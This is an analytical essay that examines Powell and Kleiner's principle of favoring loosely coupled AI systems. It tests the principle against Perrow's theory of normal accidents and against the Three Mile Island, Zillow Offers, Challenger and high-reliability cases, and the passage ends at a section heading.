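# Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner's case for loosely coupled AI systems

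## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In their 2023 book *The AI Dilemma*, the technology consultant Juliette Powell and the management writer and editor Art Kleiner offer seven principles for responsible technology. The sixth, "favor loosely coupled systems", depends on a theory of accidents that the American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019) set out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

Coupling is how far and how fast a change or failure in one part of a system affects the others. Perrow argued that a serious accident will eventually happen in any system that is tightly coupled and whose parts interact in unexpected ways, however careful the staff are. He reached this view through a single case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when he prepared a paper for the presidential commission on the accident.

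### Three Mile Island

The plant's reactors had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop, under high pressure, carried heat from the core to the steam generators. There it boiled water in the secondary loop, and the steam drove the turbine. The steam generators also cooled the core. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, controlled the pressure in the primary loop.

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped, probably because of a trivial fault, a leak of water into the air lines that worked the valves of a purifying unit. The turbine shut down within two seconds and the reactor after eight, both as designed. But a core keeps giving off heat after fission stops, at first about 6 percent of its former output, so it still has to be cooled.

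Three emergency pumps started, and an operator saw that they were running. He did not see that a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay made little difference to the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

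The serious damage came from a relief valve on top of the pressurizer. It opened when the pressure rose, as it should, but thirteen seconds into the accident it failed to close, and cooling water began to drain out of the primary loop. A light on the panel led the operators to believe the valve had shut. Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* explains that the utility had installed this indicator after an earlier failure of the valve, and that it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

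The operators also could not see how much water covered the core. The reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, so the designers had provided no gauge for its water level. The crew relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, which was rising partly because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water out of the core and into the pressurizer. Two minutes into the accident, two large emergency pumps had automatically begun to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the plant. So about two and a half minutes after the pumps started, they shut off one and cut the other to a trickle, which left the core with too little water.

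The design left the crew little time to recover. Perrow pointed out that steam generators of this make could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 minutes in reactors from other builders. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the computer printout fell as much as an hour and a half behind events. But the speed of events does not fully explain the accident, because the relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and closing a backup valve early on would have kept the accident minor. The crew made their worst decision within five minutes, based on misleading readings, and then spent two hours responding to a problem they did not have. By the time someone closed the backup valve, the top of the core was out of the water. More than half of the core melted, though the NRC found no detectable effects on anyone's health.

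In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four if it had occurred alone. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a summary for university students of Perrow's 1984 book, lists them as the loss of the cooling pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. All four occurred within the first thirteen seconds. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but held that this did not explain its fundamental causes. Perrow, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), was blunter: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

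An earlier incident casts some doubt on that verdict. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also throttled the emergency pumps. The plant was running at only nine percent of capacity, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants, but it sat in the company's offices until after Three Mile Island. Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, since utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year. His reply is only half convincing, because the memo described the same mistake the Three Mile Island operators later made. But he also drew a lesson that matters for anyone who recommends loose coupling. He wrote that "loose coupling muffles warnings", since each plant was tightly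 coupled inside but only loosely coupled to the rest of the industry.

### Interactions and coupling

In the 1981 article Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms. The 1984 book pulled them apart into two dimensions.

Interactions between parts are linear when they follow an expected sequence that operators can see and understand, and complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor readily see. Perrow called this second property interactive complexity. He contrasted an assembly line, where a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end, with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. Reusing the heat saves fuel, but it also means that trouble in one stage affects the other. Crowded equipment, shared components and indirect readings, such as the pressurizer level,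 add to complexity. Complexity is a matter of degree. According to Piccard, a system may be dangerous when perhaps 90 percent of its interactions are linear instead of 99 percent.

A system is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that a failure in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Perrow gave several marks by which to recognize one:

- Steps cannot wait. A chemical reaction proceeds at its own pace, and a hot core needs cooling now.
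- The order of the steps is fixed.
- Only one route leads to the goal. A carmaker can change materials or buy in a subassembly, while a hydroelectric dam offers few such choices.
- There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.
- Designers must build in the safeguards and substitutes beforehand. In a loosely coupled system people can often improvise them on the spot.

Orton and Weick (1990), two organization scholars at the University of Michigan, define coupling by whether a system's parts respond to one another and whether they keep separate identities. Leading Sapiens (2024), a website on leadership, quotes them as calling a system tightly coupled if it has "responsiveness without distinctiveness" and decoupled if it has distinctiveness without responsiveness. A loosely coupled system has both, so its parts can fail, pause or be replaced separately. Loose coupling therefore does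 not mean a weak or absent connection. Two offices that never communicate are decoupled, even if each is safe from the other's mistakes. Writers on accidents are less strict and often use "decoupling" for any loosening of the links.

Perrow crossed his two dimensions to make a chart with four parts, the same chart on which Powell and Kleiner later placed AI.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
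|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

Universities show that a system can be complex without being dangerous. Their departments, courses and committees affect one another in unplanned ways, which Perrow remarked that universities value. But they also have slack, since another teacher can take over from an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Rail transport has little slack, but people understand how its parts interact. Failures both combine unexpectedly and spread too fast to stop only in systems that are complex and have little slack, such as nuclear plants.

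A system's position on the chart can also change. Perrow wrote that air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow lanes put more room between aircraft.

### Normal accidents and component failures

In a normal accident, which Perrow also called a system accident, several small failures interact unexpectedly in a complex, tightly coupled system. "Normal" means that the possibility is inherent in the system, not that such accidents are frequent. Most accidents are not of this kind. In a component failure accident, such as a dam giving way, a part breaks and the consequences follow a foreseeable path, even if they are terrible. Piccard reports Perrow's rough estimates that American nuclear plants produce about 3,000 event reports a year and that a tenth of these events are serious enough to count as accidents. By the same estimates, 5 to 10 percent of those accidents,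 or 15 to 30 a year, are system accidents, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system still fails. He therefore excluded Chernobyl, Fukushima, the Bhopal chemical leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which he attributed to management failures. By this standard, his founding example, Three Mile Island, is also doubtful. In the 2001 article, he wrote that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He argued that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had, but one accident cannot prove what would have happened under different conditions.

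Coupling also matters outside this narrow class. A dam is tightly coupled, so when one component fails, the others fail too. Such a cascading failure can start without any mysterious interaction. Perrow similarly said that complexity and coupling had aided the management disasters on his list without causing them. Someone who doubts that any accident is inevitable can still have good reason to want looser coupling.

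Perrow was most skeptical of the usual engineering response to a failure, which is to add a safeguard. Every added alarm, backup or valve is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was itself a recent safety improvement. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Written instructions can also backfire. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer told operators to keep the emergency pumps running. Perrow noted that this proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that the advice went back to something close to the old rule.

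Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept this argument about backups but deny that it leads to Perrow's pessimism. They object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and that it is among the least effective. Engineers can also remove a hazard, use a safer material, simplify the design or loosen the coupling, and these measures often reduce complexity. Designers can also limit harm without foreseeing every accident. A lifeboat, for example, works whatever sank the ship. This is a strong criticism of the claim that accidents are inevitable. It also supports Powell and Kleiner's principle, because it makes loose coupling something that engineers can choose.

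### Who should decide in an emergency

Perrow argues that tight coupling and complex interactions call for opposite ways of distributing authority among the people who run a system. Tight coupling calls for central control because events move fast, the order of steps is fixed, and only those at the top can see the state of the whole system. Staff must therefore carry out prescribed responses immediately, without debate. Complex interactions call for decentralized control because, when small failures combine in a way that no manual covers, only the people close to the equipment have a chance of working out what is happening. They need the freedom to act on what they find.

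In three parts of the chart, one form of control is enough. A railway can centralize, a university can leave decisions to its departments, and a factory with linear processes and plenty of slack can do either. A nuclear plant needs centralized and decentralized control at the same time, and Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for one organization to provide both. The crew at Three Mile Island followed the prescribed response, and it was wrong. In Perrow's account, the insight of someone who arrived two hours later with a fresh eye kept the damage from getting worse. But a crew free to improvise in every emergency would also make mistakes, and in a tightly coupled plant those mistakes would spread quickly. Perrow found that risky systems usually erred toward centralization, which he attributed partly to the preferences of managers and designers. Researchers who study high-reliability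 organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, believe that some organizations do combine the two.

### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Since neither better training nor more safeguards would remove the danger, Perrow asked which technologies society should keep. He compared each one's potential for catastrophe with the cost of doing without it. In Piccard's summary, Perrow would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because they could kill on a vast scale and he thought the alternatives affordable. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

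Besides the theory of accidents, these judgments depend on estimates of what the alternatives cost and decisions about how much risk is acceptable. A reader could therefore accept everything Perrow wrote about coupling and still want nuclear power. His forecast also has a mixed record. In 1984 he wrote that he expected a major nuclear accident within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986, but he later said it was not a normal accident.

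Looser coupling was only a small part of this early program, and Collins notes in a review of the book, titled *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, that Perrow does not dwell on it. Perrow discussed it more in later work. In 2001 he listed redesign for looser coupling alongside abandonment and scaling back, and complained that there was no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top of reactors. In the 2012 essay he recommended modular systems, whose separate parts connect only at defined points, so that a failure in one module does not spread to the rest and engineers can test each module separately. He supported this mainly with economic history, comparing the giant textile mills of New England with the small firms of Philadelphia, and gave no accident figures.

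Perrow acknowledged that tight coupling often makes a process fast and cheap. Canada's reactors, which he described as reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American ones, were also far less efficient. Some of his evidence was more encouraging. Before January 1, 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off failures around the world. Many failures did occur, but they stayed isolated. Perrow attributed this partly to extensive repairs beforehand, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. A plant or a payment network may be rigid inside and still have only loose links to everything around it.

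## Powell and Kleiner's argument

Four of the seven principles in Powell and Kleiner's *The AI Dilemma* concern AI systems themselves: be intentional about risk to humans, open the closed box, reclaim data rights, and confront and question bias. The other three concern the organizations that create AI: hold stakeholders accountable, favor loosely coupled systems, and embrace creative friction. The principle of favoring loosely coupled systems, the sixth, is therefore mainly advice about management. The publisher describes it as a call for organizations loose enough that people can isolate and resolve a problem in one area before it spreads.

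In an earlier catalogue description of *The AI Dilemma*, the principle came fourth and was called "Favor Loosely Coupled Architecture". The advice was already to redesign AI teams and organizations for diverse thinking and flexible responses, although the word "architecture" suggests software.

Powell and Kleiner write about "Triple-A" systems, meaning algorithmic, autonomous and automated ones. According to Kirkus Reviews (2023), they hold that these systems depend as much on people and institutions as on the technology. They therefore treat AI risk as a management problem.

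### The argument step by step

Powell and Kleiner (2023), in *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, an essay for the magazine Reason, give the reasoning behind the principle. It runs in five steps:

1. AI belongs with the complex, tightly coupled technologies. Perrow's chart included neither AI nor software, but by his criteria the authors place AI next to nuclear plants, space missions and DNA sequencing. A fault in one element can set off effects that nobody anticipated.
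2. Optimization removes slack. An algorithm with a single goal gives up flexibility wherever flexibility costs something, so the parts of an operation come to depend more closely on one another.
3. Opaque models leave people little room to adjust. Users who cannot see how a model works can only accept its output or reject it.
4. Organizations add coupling of their own. The danger is greatest when a complex, tightly coupled AI system operates inside a complex, tightly coupled organization, which has no way to absorb the failure.
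5. Nobody can predict or prevent every failure in detail, so the way to make the whole system safer is to loosen it.

Powell and Kleiner's argument applies even if AI is neither intelligent nor hostile. They write that only what these systems do and how they grow matters, not whether we think they are intelligent. An ordinary forecasting program can cause the trouble they describe.

The first step is too sweeping, because a particular use of AI has a fixed place on Perrow's chart but AI as a whole does not. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, also applied the chart to AI. They judged that the models of the time were complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, though they expected that to change. Their examples suggest that coupling depends on what a model connects to. In one, children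 used Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to order toys without their parents' knowledge, which was possible only because it was linked to a credit card. Without that link, the same speech software would have misunderstood the situation without charging anyone.

Powell and Kleiner also use Perrow's terms more loosely than he did. They tie complexity to size, arguing that the head of a start-up in one loft can see what everyone is doing, while executives of a large company must rely on indirect signs such as sales results and performance reviews. The comparison with the operators at Three Mile Island is apt, but Perrow's complexity is about unexpected interactions, and a large organization can have few of them. They also describe loosely coupled systems as "open and diverse", which is not part of Perrow's definition. Openness to the outside can supply alternatives but also give failures more ways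 to enter the system.

Powell and Kleiner base their account of organizations on everyday comparisons. A corner shop can deal with each complaint in its own way, but a branch of a large chain has to follow the company's procedures, so a mistake in the procedures reaches every branch. Powell and Kleiner think executives favor the chain's arrangement because they grew up in industries where a few people made decisions for millions.

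### The algorithm that keeps no reserve stock

Powell and Kleiner illustrate how optimization tightens a system with an imagined AI that allocates production resources in a supply chain, with maximum output as its only goal. Reserve stock adds nothing to output on a normal day and costs money to hold, so the algorithm stops keeping any. It follows the company's strategy exactly, and the supply chain fails under stress. They compare this with the shortages of protective equipment, semiconductor chips, diapers and infant formula during and after the first months of COVID-19.

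Suppose a factory uses 100 chips a day and holds 1,000 in reserve. If its supplier closes for a week, the factory keeps running and its customers are unaffected. If an algorithm has cut the reserve to zero, the same closure stops the factory on the first day, and its customers soon stop too if they have cut their own reserves in the same way.

The example is hypothetical, and the problem comes more from the program's goal than from optimization itself. A program that accounted for the cost of running out of chips would keep some in stock. Companies were also cutting their inventories long before they used machine learning, so the pandemic shortages are weak evidence about AI.

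Powell and Kleiner draw on Alan Chan to argue that choosing a better goal is harder than it sounds. They call him a software designer, and he appears to be the researcher who now studies the governance of AI agents at GovAI, a research organization. Chan applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Loss of Control*, a 2021 paper for a workshop on responsible AI at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Powell and Kleiner report his view that some innate aspects of AI make whatever it touches more complex and more tightly coupled, even when the engineers set out to build "responsible AI".

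Chan starts with the information a system receives. Designers choose which features of the world it takes into account, and they may learn that they left out an important one only after an accident. The instruments that supply the data can also be wrong, as at Three Mile Island. Bianchi and colleagues cite his paper for a related point, that models often perform poorly on data unlike the data they learned from, with unwanted results when people use them in the real world. In the supply-chain case, an algorithm trained on data from ten calm years would rate shortages as very unlikely and still cut the reserve.

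Missing features and faulty instruments are a good reason to keep more slack than the data seem to justify, but less clearly a reason to think that AI tightens coupling. They make a system harder to understand, which in Perrow's terms is complexity. A bad forecast that sits in a report for a month can do little damage, and the coupling comes from the decision to place orders automatically based on the forecast.

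### Opacity and the choice to accept or reject

John Sviokla, who holds a Harvard doctorate in management information systems, supplies the third step. He told Powell and Kleiner that if he cannot see the weights a system gives to different factors, "then it is de facto tightly coupled". He cannot question the system's assumptions and can only watch what it does, guess how it works, and use it or reject it.

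Taken literally, this wrongly equates opacity with coupling. A doctor who doesn't understand how a program analyzes an X-ray may still have a day to order another test, while even a simple trading rule may lose a fortune before anyone can intervene.

Sviokla's point does fit one of Perrow's marks of tight coupling, the lack of alternatives. Someone who understands a pricing model can correct its assumption about interest rates and keep the rest, but someone who doesn't must switch off the whole model, which may cost too much if the business depends on it. Opacity therefore makes a system harder to repair piece by piece, and people may leave a faulty one running as a result. The remedy belongs as much to Powell and Kleiner's second principle, "open the closed box", as to their sixth.

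### Zillow Offers

Powell and Kleiner's main real-world example of a tightly coupled AI system is Zillow Offers, a service launched in 2018 through which the American property website Zillow bought and resold homes. Algorithms used data such as a home's age, condition and zip code to predict which homes would gain value. Powell and Kleiner write that the system failed to allow for the uncertainty of the pandemic. By November 2021, Zillow had sold only 17,000 of the 27,000 homes it had bought. It closed the service, cut about 2,000 jobs, a quarter of its staff, and wrote off $304 million. Powell and Kleiner suggest that decoupling the home-buying business from the website might have saved the company, or at least part of its reputation.

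Their figures are sound but understate the loss. The property news service RISMedia (2021) reported that Zillow still held about 9,800 homes, which fits their numbers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put its staff at roughly 8,000. However, the $304 million covered only the third quarter of 2021. Zillow Group (2021) forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses on homes in the fourth quarter in its statement announcing the closure. It added $175 million to $230 million for winding the business down in a call with investors the same day. These losses and costs total roughly $720 million to $800 million.

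The company also did not need saving, as it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. The division that ran its website earned $130 million in the same quarter that its homes division lost $422 million before tax.

#### What caused the loss

Zillow's managers blamed their forecasts. The business had to predict prices three to six months ahead, and it aimed to come within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it resold. In the second quarter of 2021, prices rose faster than the models had predicted, and Zillow made 5.76 percent. The chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said the company had decided to grow after a good first quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Then price growth slowed, and Zillow found it had paid more for many homes than it could expect to recover. It forecast a loss of 5 to 7 percent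 for the fourth quarter.

Zillow was not alone in its mistake. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, says that "COVID broke our models", so a second opinion from another forecaster might not have helped Zillow.

Zillow gave up instead of improving the models because of the capital involved. The chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But the business needed to be far larger to make steady profits, and he spoke of ten or twenty times its size. At that scale, he said, errors like these would probably put the whole company at risk at some point.

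Coupling did play a part, mostly inside the home-buying business. Zillow expected most of its fourth-quarter losses on homes to come from those it had agreed to buy but did not yet own, and it was going to buy them anyway. A shortage of renovation workers and Zillow's overestimate of how fast it could expand also delayed resales, and the longer it held a home, the more the price could move. The steps could not wait and there was little slack, both of which are Perrow's marks of tight coupling.

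More slack would have reduced the loss even with the same bad forecasts. Zillow could have capped its monthly purchases or set an interruption point, where a process stops until a person or a separate check lets it continue. The second-quarter profit was nearly three times the error Zillow had allowed for, so it was already evidence that the forecasts were unreliable. A rule that halted buying whenever results left the two-point range, in either direction, might have prevented many of the third-quarter purchases.

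#### Would separation have helped?

Powell and Kleiner propose a different remedy, which is to separate the home-buying business from the website. An independent company with the same algorithms would have made the same faulty forecasts and the same bids. It would still have lost money, but the loss would have fallen on its own owners and lenders rather than the website's.

It might also have made the loss smaller. Barton said that Zillow had devoted all the profits of its core business to this one product. An independent company would have had less money to spend, though it would have had more trouble reaching the size it needed.

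The failure of Zillow Offers spread surprisingly little to Zillow's other businesses. Revenue in the website division grew 16 percent over the year. The mortgage division was more exposed because Zillow Offers had supplied the leads for about 70 percent of its home-purchase loans. Zillow expected the division's revenue to fall, partly for that reason. Powell and Kleiner's point about reputation is stronger. About 90 percent of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer did not sell to it, and Barton admitted that some were "pretty miffed". A real estate agent, Sean Gotcher, made a viral video accusing the company of manipulating the market. The home-buying business would probably have done less harm to Zillow's reputation if it had operated under another name.

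In Perrow's terms, this was closer to a component failure than to a normal accident. One part, the price forecast, failed, and anyone could have traced beforehand how that would lead to losses. The case supports keeping slack between a prediction and a purchase, but it provides little evidence about mysterious interactions.

### The remedies

Most of the remedies in the Reason essay concern the organization around the AI:

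- Move decisions to the lowest possible level and as close as possible to the point of action.
- Make sure that every part of the organization can operate autonomously.
- Encourage people to communicate freely, so that no small group becomes the only source of knowledge on an important issue.
- Bring people together regularly to learn from one another, so that departments do not compete.
- Set up a risk audit and oversight group with diverse members, under someone who understands loose coupling.
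- Add redundancy, for example by finding other vendors and investing in local sources.

The trade publication SupplyChainBrain, which interviewed Kleiner, likewise summarizes the sixth principle as diversified decision-making, redundant systems, and better risk audit and oversight. Powell and Kleiner contrast NASA, which had two space shuttle disasters, with the film studio Pixar as their examples of tight and loose organization.

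A second supplier gives the company a substitute when the first one fails, and adds little that can interact with the machinery. This makes it different from the redundancy Perrow distrusted, such as another alarm on a control panel.

Local autonomy is harder to reconcile with Perrow's view that tightly coupled technology needs central control. If a company lets every branch adjust a shared pricing algorithm, one branch's mistake can affect the others. The company would first have to loosen the coupling, for instance by giving each branch its own copy of the algorithm with its own limits. Powell and Kleiner offer little guidance on how to engineer this. They credit Perrow with an alternative, which is to concentrate on one or two activities and centralize decisions around those simple goals.

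Powell and Kleiner combine autonomy with regular contact, which answers Perrow's point that loose coupling muffles warnings. They also have reason to think that central control muffles them. *Four Logics of Power*, a chapter of their book released by the publisher, Berrett-Koehler, describes how warnings that don't fit customers' immediate needs get lost on the way up a large company. The specialists who prepare slides for top executives may include only what they think the sponsors want to hear.

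Powell and Kleiner write that chatbots could either tighten or loosen a complex system. They could tighten it by intensifying communication within it and by automating the ways companies control behavior. They could loosen it by offering alternative links and making it easier to find other views, or to find an outsider who respects the organization's priorities. Powell and Kleiner give no example of either effect. The loosening effect is doubtful when everyone in a company consults the same chatbot, because it then becomes the single source of knowledge that Powell and Kleiner warn against.

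### Stopping a running system

The essay contains no advice on interrupting a running AI system, including who may stop it, what should trigger a stop, and what happens to work already under way. Unfinished work mattered a great deal at Zillow, where the contracts remained in force after the decision to close. Bianchi and colleagues are more specific and propose a confirmation step before an AI system acts.

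Powell and Kleiner compare a tightly coupled system to a floor covered with standing dominoes and remark that stopping the fall once it has begun is "much harder than you would think". If so, the time to act is before the first domino falls, by leaving gaps in the rows. Applied to AI, that would mean building stopping places into a system in advance instead of relying on someone to intervene in an emergency. The publisher's phrase about isolating problems before they spread also suggests this approach. But this is an inference from a comparison and a summary, and anyone who cites the sixth principle in support of off switches or approval steps is extending it.

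### Kleiner's views in 2026

Kleiner came closer to these practical questions in *The Human Reckoning*, a 2026 interview with the consulting firm RGP, though he did not mention loose coupling. The questions he wanted leaders to ask before automating anything included "When it fails, how will we know?" and what the early signs of failure would be. Slack is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time. The signs can be easy to misread. At Zillow, for example, an early sign of unreliable forecasts was an unexpectedly good quarter.

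He also thought that a specific person should answer for what an AI system does, and that anyone it affects should be able to contest the result and reach someone with the power to change it. People could then get a single bad decision reversed, but this would not prevent the system from making more of them.

His view of chatbots was warier than the one in the 2023 essay. He said users will probably get "orthodoxy and groupthink" unless they ask a model what they are missing.

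Kleiner's last addition was that the infrastructure of AI should stay open, under universally accepted standards, instead of belonging to a handful of firms. Open standards would make it easier to replace one supplier with another, which is a form of loose coupling. He was not very worried about AI taking over, because he expected enough people to build their own software to keep the world pluralistic, even if a few companies owned the platforms. That confidence seems misplaced when it comes to accidents, because if a million people's software runs on the same model, a fault in that model can affect all of them at once.

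## Whether looser organizations are safer

Powell and Kleiner begin their contrast between NASA and Pixar with the loss of two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard.

### NASA and Pixar

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. NASA had been flying shuttles with damaged O-rings since 1981 and had labeled the damage an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent five years studying the launch decision, called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as a process in which production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture make departures from safety rules routine.

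Foam from Columbia's fuel tank struck a wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. Managers had again ignored engineers' warnings. A few days after the accident, the head of the shuttle program held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan, who joined the official investigation, said that someone in that job might have said the same about the O-rings before 1986.

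At Pixar, a director whose film is in trouble can ask a group of colleagues called the "brain trust" for a frank critique. The Reason essay quotes Pixar's cofounder Ed Catmull, who considered it crucial that the group "has no authority". Its members can then be candid, and the director can listen without feeling under orders. When Pixar tried this in its technical departments, it failed until everyone understood that the reviewers were only peers giving feedback.

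This contrast is weak evidence about safety. A studio can survive a bad film and can rework a scene for months before release, but nobody can revise a launch once it has happened. The two organizations also differ in almost everything besides coupling. A fairer test would compare many organizations doing the same hazardous work. Perrow praised a study of this kind by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, which measured complexity and coupling at petrochemical plants and supported his theory. But the study tested the plants' technology, not how their managers shared authority.

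The brain trust would also be a poor model for a launch decision. The night before Challenger flew, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. They gave candid expert advice but had no authority over the decision, and managers overruled them.

### Was Challenger a normal accident?

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book on the Challenger disaster, quotes her as writing that the disaster "can justifiably be classed as a normal accident". After Columbia she put it differently, writing that both accidents had systemic origins and "thus both might have been prevented".

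Perrow disagreed with her. In the afterword to a new edition of *Normal Accidents* (1999), he described how managers told the engineers to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. He called the decision an "exercise of organizational power" and added: "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power." He did fault the engineers for failing to arrange their data to make the effect of temperature hard to dispute. In his 2001 article, he listed Challenger among accidents that were clearly avoidable and not truly system accidents.

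This undercuts Powell and Kleiner's use of the case. They report that Vaughan drew on Perrow to explain why a complex, tightly coupled NASA was prone to major errors, but do not mention that Perrow rejected that reading of Challenger. Perrow's own criteria for tight coupling support his view. The rocket was tightly coupled, since nobody can shut off a solid-fuel booster once it is burning, but the decision to launch was not, because NASA had enough slack to wait for a warmer day and its managers chose not to.

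Powell and Kleiner can reply that Perrow's account fits their remedies, if not their diagnosis. They want decisions made as close as possible to the point of action. By Allinson's account, the Thiokol engineers unanimously opposed the launch and four managers reversed their recommendation, so Challenger would not have flown if the decision had been the engineers'. Senior NASA managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the engineers' resistance. The middle managers had not told them, and no rule required them to. Freer communication, which Powell and Kleiner also recommend, might have been enough to stop the launch.

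Their advice that every part of an organization should be able to operate autonomously has no such support. AHRQ's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health research agency's summary of Vaughan's book, lists knowledge scattered across secretive silos as one of the causes she identified. This suggests that parts of NASA were too loosely connected.

Redundancy helps only if the backup does not depend on the part it is meant to replace. According to Dulac and colleagues, the decision to launch Challenger rested partly on the presence of a backup O-ring, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

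NASA also could not have let any engineer stop any flight. Dulac and colleagues note that the shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers on a little over 4,000 critical components, each waiver allowing flight despite a possible problem. Engineers had known about the foam for two decades without fully understanding it. If every open question had grounded the shuttle, it would never have flown, so people with the power to stop a launch also need an agreed way to tell which problems justify stopping one.

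### Can disciplined organizations manage tight coupling?

Partly in reaction to Perrow's 1984 book, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied high-reliability organizations, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. They concluded that such organizations can combine central and local control, which Perrow had thought might be impossible. On an aircraft carrier, officers command through a strict hierarchy, but the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Long training and shared priorities let people act alone without working against each other.

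Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied these ideas to AI, starting from five habits that the researchers described. The organizations expect kinds of failure they have never seen, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They bring in people with different training so that someone will question the obvious explanation. A small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing. Teams practice improvising. Authority depends on expertise, so anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of near misses go to everyone instead of up a fixed chain.

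Dietterich wants AI systems to use these practices too, such as combining several different models so that an error in one matters less, and monitoring their own behavior for anomalies. He also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also got 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of all alarms. Officers can check each alarm before acting at a public event, but not when a body camera raises one during an armed confrontation.

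Dietterich's two cases differ in coupling, though he does not mention it. The software and its error rate could be identical in both, and only the time between the alarm and the response changes. His rule therefore agrees with Powell and Kleiner's principle.

His last proposal is riskier. He would have AI systems monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency and similar faults, and give those systems the power to halt operations. Perrow's objection to added safeguards applies here, because a monitor that wrongly detects a fault could stop work at a dangerous moment.

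Dulac and colleagues offer a stronger reply to the high-reliability researchers. They argue that the organizations those researchers studied were loosely coupled all along. Air traffic control keeps aircraft well apart and divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which is the opposite of complexity in Perrow's sense. If Dulac and colleagues are right, the safety record of these organizations is evidence for loose coupling.

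This reply goes too far, because Perrow's own chart puts airways and power grids among the tightly coupled systems, though with linear interactions. Dietterich also lists nuclear plants, which are both complex and tightly coupled, among the researchers' cases. A fairer reading is that discipline can make tight coupling safe when people understand how the parts interact, but its record in complex systems is less reassuring. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found high-reliability theory inadequate.

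The dispute also counts against one of Powell and Kleiner's remedies when work is both complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues cite the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which the people responsible for ship design, harbor design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and operation each made decisions without knowing how they affected the others. Full local autonomy would make this lack of coordination worse.

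A limited version of the claim that looser organizations are safer is still defensible. Dulac and colleagues point out that a sailor on an aircraft carrier can make only one decision about a landing, to abort it, and that the conditions for doing so are simple. Organizations can give many people the power to stop something while keeping the power to start it in a few hands. This works when stopping is safe and the delay is acceptable, as is usually the case for a carrier in peacetime. It is harder in combat, or for an agency like NASA that has to justify its budget with launches.

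### Hazards that people already knew about

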